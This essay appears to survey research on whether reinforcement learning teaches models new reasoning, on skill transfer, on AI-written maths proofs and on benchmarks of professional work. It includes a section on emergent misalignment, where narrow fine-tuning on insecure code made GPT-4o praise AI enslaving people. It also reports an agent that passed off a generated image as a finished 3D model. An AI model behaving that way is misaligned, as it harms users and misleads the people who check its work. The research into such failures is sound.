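In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes every step itself, without being shown the answer. The method also provides a standard of right and wrong, which Sutton considers essential. But it can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally, so it is unclear whether it teaches anything new.

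Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k measures the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. It is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all. For example, a model that succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts at a problem has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

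Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were clearly better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. In a separate training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

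Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256 if it concentrates the model's attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems on 2 per cent of attempts, then after training solve 80 of them half the time and the other 20 never. Its pass@1 would rise from 2 to 40 per cent, but its pass@256 would fall from 99.4 to 80 per cent.

Lucky guesses could also help the base models at large k. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The pattern was the same in programming,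 where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. The base model gave high probabilities to solutions from its trained version, although this was checked on only two AIME problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, however, raised scores no matter how many attempts per problem the tests allowed. In these experiments, only imitation introduced new methods, because a teacher can demonstrate a method that the student would never try.

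Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, similarly concluded that current methods can make a model's existing successes more reliable while losing access to other correct solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides more mixed evidence. It examined 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. But when the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent, even under marking that ignored the answer's format. They describe this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

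### Small improvements in long solutions

Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, is an awkward way to define what a model can do. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random typing would eventually solve any problem given enough attempts. One success in 256 attempts also doesn't help an accountant who can't tell which answer is right. If a model fails all 256 times, we learn only that its success rate on that problem is probably below about 1 per cent.

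This matters because small improvements multiply over a long solution. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time, and training raises this to 90 per cent. If every step must be right, these are the chances of solving a problem in one attempt:

| Chance of getting each step right | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

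With 256 attempts at a 20-step problem, the base model would have about one chance in 4,000 of solving it. The trained model would solve one in eight such problems at the first attempt. Training has taught it no new kind of step, so the base model arguably already had the necessary skills, but the ability to solve 20-step problems is new in practice.

The same numbers show why the order of training problems matters. Given eight attempts at a ten-step problem, the base model would fail all eight more than 99 per cent of the time and learn nothing. Given eight attempts at a three-step problem, it would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time. It could therefore improve on short problems first, and would then be able to solve some longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the standard method gets no useful signal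 from the problems that most need a new approach.

Longer and better-organised training seems to extend what models can do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 experiment with unusually long reinforcement learning, as evidence of progress on puzzles where the base model did poorly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles and 14.7 per cent on mathematics after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. Gains like these could still come from greater reliability on problems the model sometimes solved before.

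*RL Grokking Recipe* tests this more directly, using families of artificial puzzles that require strategies unlike those in the training data. After training in stages, a model fully solved one such family. The result is narrow, and the solutions were easy to check automatically, but it counts against any claim that reinforcement learning can only repeat what a base model already does well.

Most of this evidence also comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues studied the methods of early 2025 and left open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its base version. Companies have since greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, and they rarely release the base models that outsiders would need to repeat the comparison.

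### Combining skills and changing the rules

Reinforcement learning could also help a model combine skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that needed two together. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69 per cent, but the gains did not reliably carry over to the combined problems. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a different strategy from the one used in training, it usually stayed close to zero.

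Models solve combined problems more accurately when their training includes combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first became part of the second, then tested them on chains of three. The training raised accuracy on these chains from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion.

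The models may have learned a new skill at combining problems, or they may only have become more reliable at each one. Raising accuracy on single problems from 74 to 89 per cent would by itself raise accuracy on chains of three from about 40 to about 70 per cent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need each model's accuracy on the single problems.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) addresses a similar confusion between longer problems and new combinations. It uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions differ in structure. In (2 + 7) × (5 − 1) the two halves are independent, while in 40 − (6 × (5 − 2)) each operation depends on the one inside it. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and use structures they had not seen before.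 They learned balanced structures like the first example earliest, and remained weak on structures that nest to the right, like the second. So the models learned to reuse parts of solutions, though not equally well in every arrangement.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on sample answers. In one task, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

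| Accuracy under the new rule | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| City described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| City shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rule in all four versions, and reinforcement learning made it better. The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is probably too large to reflect a loss of spatial understanding. A model that had learned always to answer with a compass direction would get nearly every step wrong even if it could work out the route. In the card task, reinforcement learning gained only three or four percentage points, and the model still failed most of the time.

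The title's contrast is also too simple. Chu and colleagues did some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in every case, because otherwise the model's answers were too erratic for reinforcement learning to work. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings, and tries to close the remaining gap by filtering the examples. If that succeeds, part of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the data rather than the reward. We would expect this if, as Patel argues, imitation and learning from reward are closely related.

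### New mathematics

Researchers can test whether a model goes past its examples by giving it unsolved problems, because no training text can contain their solutions. This test doesn't require comparing two versions of a model, but researchers do have to check that the problems really are unsolved. In 2025, for example, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published work that he had missed.

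On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger body of work, 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems after its models had saturated its existing mathematics tests. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results for around 9 per cent of the problems it tried.

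International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Another claimed result, from a separate manuscript, is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies the same for all real parts greater than 1/2.

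Mathematicians have confirmed few of these results so far. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results.

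A Lean check is strong evidence that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. People still have to confirm that these express the original problem and that the result is new. The other 58 per cent rest on ordinary written proofs, which OpenAI admits may contain errors. They may also take a long time to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

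News reports also disagree about what outside experts said. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times says the group described the collection as including solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings. The second account is more specific and fits better with how quickly OpenAI had to make corrections.

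It is also unclear how much help the model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and reproduce the results. The prompts affect what the successes show, because a prompt that suggests an approach, rather than only stating the problem, may supply the hardest part of the work.

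The same question is at the centre of a dispute over OpenAI's September claim to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Information Age, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, even a correct proof could be poor evidence that the model went beyond what people had given it.

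### Is recombination enough?

Even so, the computer-checked proofs are difficult to dismiss. If a reasonable share of them are new and state the problems correctly, then models can solve problems whose solutions were not in their training data. Neither memorisation nor a vote among teachers who all failed to solve those problems could explain that.

Sceptics can cite Tao's view that earlier results on Erdős problems mostly recombined existing ideas. The usual reply, that most human research does the same, is a good one, because a new combination that solves an old problem is a discovery whether a person or a model finds it. In 2025 Tao also saw AI's most immediate value to mathematics in tedious work such as literature searches, with only isolated progress on difficult questions. He made both judgements before the October release, so they don't show what he thinks of it.

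The distinction still matters despite this reply. Nagarajan and colleagues borrow a useful classification from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who separates combining familiar ideas, exploring what a set of rules allows, and transforming the rules themselves. A model could be superhuman at the first and incapable of the third. It might then solve a great many open problems quickly but stop making progress when the remaining ones needed a new concept.

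Finding the right combination can be very hard. If a proof needs four techniques out of a thousand, there are about 41 billion ways to choose them, and the chosen four must still be fitted together. Experts have known most of the relevant techniques for years without solving the free group factor problem. If the model's solution is correct, calling it "recombination" may describe its parts accurately but does little to explain how the model found it.

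Mathematicians could test Tao's view by comparing a random sample of the verified proofs with recent human papers on problems of similar standing. They would edit both into the same style, then ask specialists who didn't know who or what had written each proof to identify its decisive step and search for earlier uses of it. If the model's decisive steps had precedents much more often than the human ones, Tao's description would capture a real difference between the two. If the rates were similar, it would describe mathematics in general.

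An experiment on an open model could also address the dispute about reinforcement learning. Researchers would choose a technique that many problems depend on, remove every trace of it from the pretraining text, and confirm that the resulting base model never used it in many thousands of attempts. They would then apply reinforcement learning to a series of problems, from easy ones that need only part of the technique to hard ones that need all of it, rewarding only correct answers. If the model discovered the technique, training would have taken it past its examples in the sense that Yue and colleagues doubt. If it learned the technique only after seeing a worked solution, that would support their view that new methods must come from a teacher.

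## Whether skills carry over to other domains and to ordinary work

A model that can prove a new theorem may still be unable to prepare a company's accounts. If chat models have one broad skill, progress in mathematics should improve their bookkeeping too. But developers may have trained them separately on mathematics, contracts, code and spreadsheets, in which case their breadth mostly reflects what developers thought worth training. Both explanations predict good scores on the tasks developers trained for. They make different predictions about other tasks and about transfer, which is improvement in one kind of task caused by training on another.

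OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's professional skills partly to better use of computers and partly to targeted training for professional settings. Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were very uneven. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and Sol scored 18.1. On a test of reading printed string quartets, where 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.84 and Sol 0.19. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored only 0.3 points higher. These scales aren't directly comparable, but the gains would probably have been more even if they had come from a single skill that improved everywhere.

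### What code teaches besides code

Chen and colleagues cited training on code as evidence of general ability, because it improves reasoning in other subjects. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code in their pretraining text. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2 per cent on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2 per cent on general knowledge, and improved performance on code itself twelvefold. The percentages are relative, so a gain of 8.2 per cent would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

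Jackson Petty and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Training on more code helped their models with mathematics and with tasks that have a structured answer, such as translating a sentence into formal notation, but it could make them worse at tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. In these small models, the benefit from code was modest and mainly appeared on tasks that resemble code.

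### What mathematics teaches besides mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 reasoning models that did well at mathematics. Many were no better than their base models at other tasks, and some were worse. The training method predicted transfer better than model size did. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved outside mathematics, while those fine-tuned on worked answers often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

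Those models also differed in their data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The researchers then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine), and on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

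| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning, planning left out | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement learning model's average on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

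Leaving out the planning test changes the picture considerably. The base model scored only 10.7 on it, although its questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Both kinds of training raised the score above 65, perhaps largely by teaching the model to finish with an answer. The same test distorts the summary measure that Huan and colleagues propose:

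transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics)

A rise from 10.7 to 65.4 is a relative gain of 511 per cent, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of the reinforcement learning model's total for other reasoning.

Some of the fine-tuned model's losses look like a similar problem in reverse. It scored 2.3 on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test where guessing would get about half right. But the coding results are hard to explain this way, because guessing rarely produces a program that passes its tests. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the coding score from 29.7 to 40.6, while fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems lowered it to 21.9.

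Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less than fine-tuning does. It changed next-token probabilities less, and mostly affected words that mark steps in an argument, such as "But" and "So". Fine-tuning also shifted many words irrelevant to the problem. Their measurements of the network's internal activity are less convincing, because on tasks needing little reasoning the average shift was similar for reinforcement learning (36.9) and fine-tuning with full reasoning (38.2), even though the reinforcement learning model improved by 7.5 points and the fine-tuned model lost more than 24.

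The transferred skill may therefore have been a habit of working through a problem and reconsidering. The base model had already learned to program, and this habit would help it use that ability. Such transfer would be useful, but it couldn't give a model knowledge of tax law that it lacked.

### When insecure code changes everything else

A harmful habit can also spread to unrelated domains. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for the idea of AI enslaving people. The original GPT-4o never answered these questions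 that way. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 6 per cent of the time.

The researchers also trained a copy on the same insecure code, but with requests explaining that the code was for a computer security class. That copy behaved almost normally. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the model must have picked up something about the intentions of someone who would write such code without warning the user.

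One explanation is that pretraining taught the model about many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Acting like a malicious character is an easy way to reproduce the examples, and it affects answers on every subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported internal features that matched such characters, and reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

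Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which fits the idea that the examples bring out something the model already contains. The researchers also varied the training schedule, but found no strong case where the model learned the narrow task equally well without the side effects.

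Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves badly on unrelated questions, is strong evidence that training on narrow examples can have broad effects. It doesn't show that skills spread as easily, because the model didn't become more competent at the unrelated questions. But it gives anyone who fine-tunes a model to do accounts a reason to test how it behaves on other subjects too.

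### From exam questions to work a client would accept

Marcus and his co-authors cited medical tests as an example of scores that hide weaknesses. Their source, *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) by Yu Gu and colleagues, tested leading models on medical questions that come with images. The models often chose the right diagnosis even without the image, which suggests they were relying on the wording or on how such questions usually turn out. Reordering the options could change their answers, and they sometimes gave persuasive explanations that were wrong. A high score is therefore weak evidence of skill at reading scans, although a correct answer without the image is not a defect in itself, since a doctor might also guess well from a patient's history.

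*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer OpenAI test that scores finished work on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one task, an account manager prepares a quotation for medical equipment. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. An AI agent is a model that can use software and work through many steps alone. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

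OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that the model won or tied on 84.9 per cent of GDPval tasks, the highest published score of this kind. The same model succeeded on only 6.3 per cent of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Mostly work freelancers had already done |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and drawings |
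| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The kind of output explains the lower score better than the length of the projects does. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the newer results, found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything slightly better. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point to a general weakness in work with images, sound and video. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of this work because its designers selected projects that people could judge by looking or listening. At its launch, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7 per cent; one agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes.

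Scores have risen quickly since then. The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in 2026, about twice the 8.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, from an earlier count that didn't include every project.) The rise can't be credited entirely to better models, because the newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their work. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, while the median project had cost its client $200.

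In one project, GPT-5.5 had to draw a floor plan and make realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. An automated judge is likely to miss this kind of substitution. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

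This is a reason for caution about the newest GDPval figures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) no longer reports how often models match professionals. It uses a version from the company Artificial Analysis, in which a language model compares different models' work. On this version, GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and Fable 5 is rated 1,760, while *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for Opus 5. Such ratings can show that models are improving, but not how many tasks they do as well as a person.

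### Half the time or four times in five

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 0.8.

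A model's time horizon can be much longer at 50 per cent reliability than at 80 per cent. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the same curve holds for easier tasks, a user who wanted nine successes in ten would have to keep to tasks that take a person about seven minutes. The 50 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the work an accountant could safely leave to the model.

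The horizons have grown from less than four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are that long. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many failures as well as successes, and a model that completes almost every task provides few failures. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20.

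Time horizons also rely on tasks that take people longer being harder for models. This holds well for software, but on the Remote Labor Index, models' success didn't fall as tasks took people longer. Models could write code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A long time horizon in software therefore doesn't necessarily extend to other jobs.

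### The engineering worked and the research did not

AI research is close to what chat models do best, since it consists largely of reading, programming and writing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers by human researchers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

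The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. Most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' trouble was in deciding what to do. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half their money unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have redesigned the work. The reviewers' criticism may not show good judgement either, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

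The study can't establish a rate of failure, because it covered only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. It is more useful for showing where the failures came from. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same faults, so they weren't peculiar to one model. The result also fits the explanation that models do best at what developers have trained them on. Engineering suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check whether code runs, whereas no program can check whether an idea deserves another week of work.

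### A profile with a zero in it

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to describe such unevenness with a theory of human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide that standard into ten abilities worth ten points each.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
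| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks for the two abilities that matter most in a written exam but less than half marks for vision, which helps to explain poor results in design work. The total is less informative because its equal weights, which are only one possible choice, let strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. A model with ten points for everything except storing memories would score 90, but it would remember nothing from previous days at work.

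*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still describes the profile as jagged, with memory storage a prominent weakness, though it relies on the 2025 results. Developers have been adding substitutes for this kind of memory. According to OpenAI, when a long coding job exceeds the amount of text Astra can see at once, it can keep notes and search the earlier text. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has to write down whatever a human colleague would learn by practice.

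### Why the economic effect has been slow

Sutskever is one of many who have noticed that models' economic effect has lagged behind their test scores. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with payroll records. Users of language models saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, and the researchers ruled out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. Their data end in 2024, before most reasoning models were released.

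Freelance work has since changed more visibly. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that entry-level projects on the freelance platform Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. In 2025, writing projects fell by 32 per cent and translation by 20 per cent. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, emphasises that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in promoting this finding, but it can be true while beginners lose work. The figures don't show how much of the overall decline AI caused.

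Weak generalisation would explain a slow effect if ordinary work is full of cases unlike those in training. The Remote Labor Index gives this some support. Its briefs contained enough information for a freelancer, so missing knowledge of the client's business can't explain most of the failures. Slow adoption can't explain them either, because the agents were given the work. But many failures could come from poor vision or clumsy use of software, which better training might fix, and the failures don't show that models fail at unusual projects in particular.

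Missing context is a better explanation where models already do well on self-contained tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results on GDPval. In an office, much of the context is never written down, such as which supplier always invoices late, and a model that stores no memories can't learn it over time. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. One likely reason is that the tools lacked the programmers' knowledge of the projects. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown may well have disappeared.

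New technology can also take decades to spread even when it works. The economist Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity didn't greatly raise American factories' productivity until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt factories around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study of AI research agents, expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. Small freelance contracts avoid most of these delays, because a client can use a chat model without rebuilding anything. The work also needs little context, so it makes sense that AI affected this market early. But models are also heavily trained in writing and translation, so we would expect the same early effect even if they generalised weakly.

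Reliability connects these explanations. Suppose a task takes an accountant 60 minutes, and checking a model's version takes 15. If the model is right with probability p and she redoes every failure, the expected time is

15 + 60 × (1 − p)

If the model is right 85 per cent of the time, she needs 24 minutes, so it is worth using. At 15.8 per cent she needs about 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the work without it. If checking takes 45 minutes, the model must be right more than 75 per cent of the time to save her any time. A firm that declines to adopt a model may therefore have judged its weaknesses correctly, and what looks like slow adoption may be partly due to the models' lack of ability.

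Researchers could separate the explanations by giving real tasks from many firms to a model with only the written brief, to the same model with the firm's files and notes from earlier jobs, and to a skilled outsider with only the brief. People at the firm would judge the results without knowing their source. If the model and the outsider both failed with only the brief, but the model succeeded with the files, the brief lacked necessary context. If the outsider succeeded and the model failed even with the files, the model lacked some ability. Those failures would be best described as weak generalisation only if, among tasks that people found equally hard, they were concentrated in the unusual ones.

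Some firms could keep the same model for two or three years to measure the effect of slow adoption. If their output per worker kept rising, the delay in productivity gains would have come largely from learning how to use the model.
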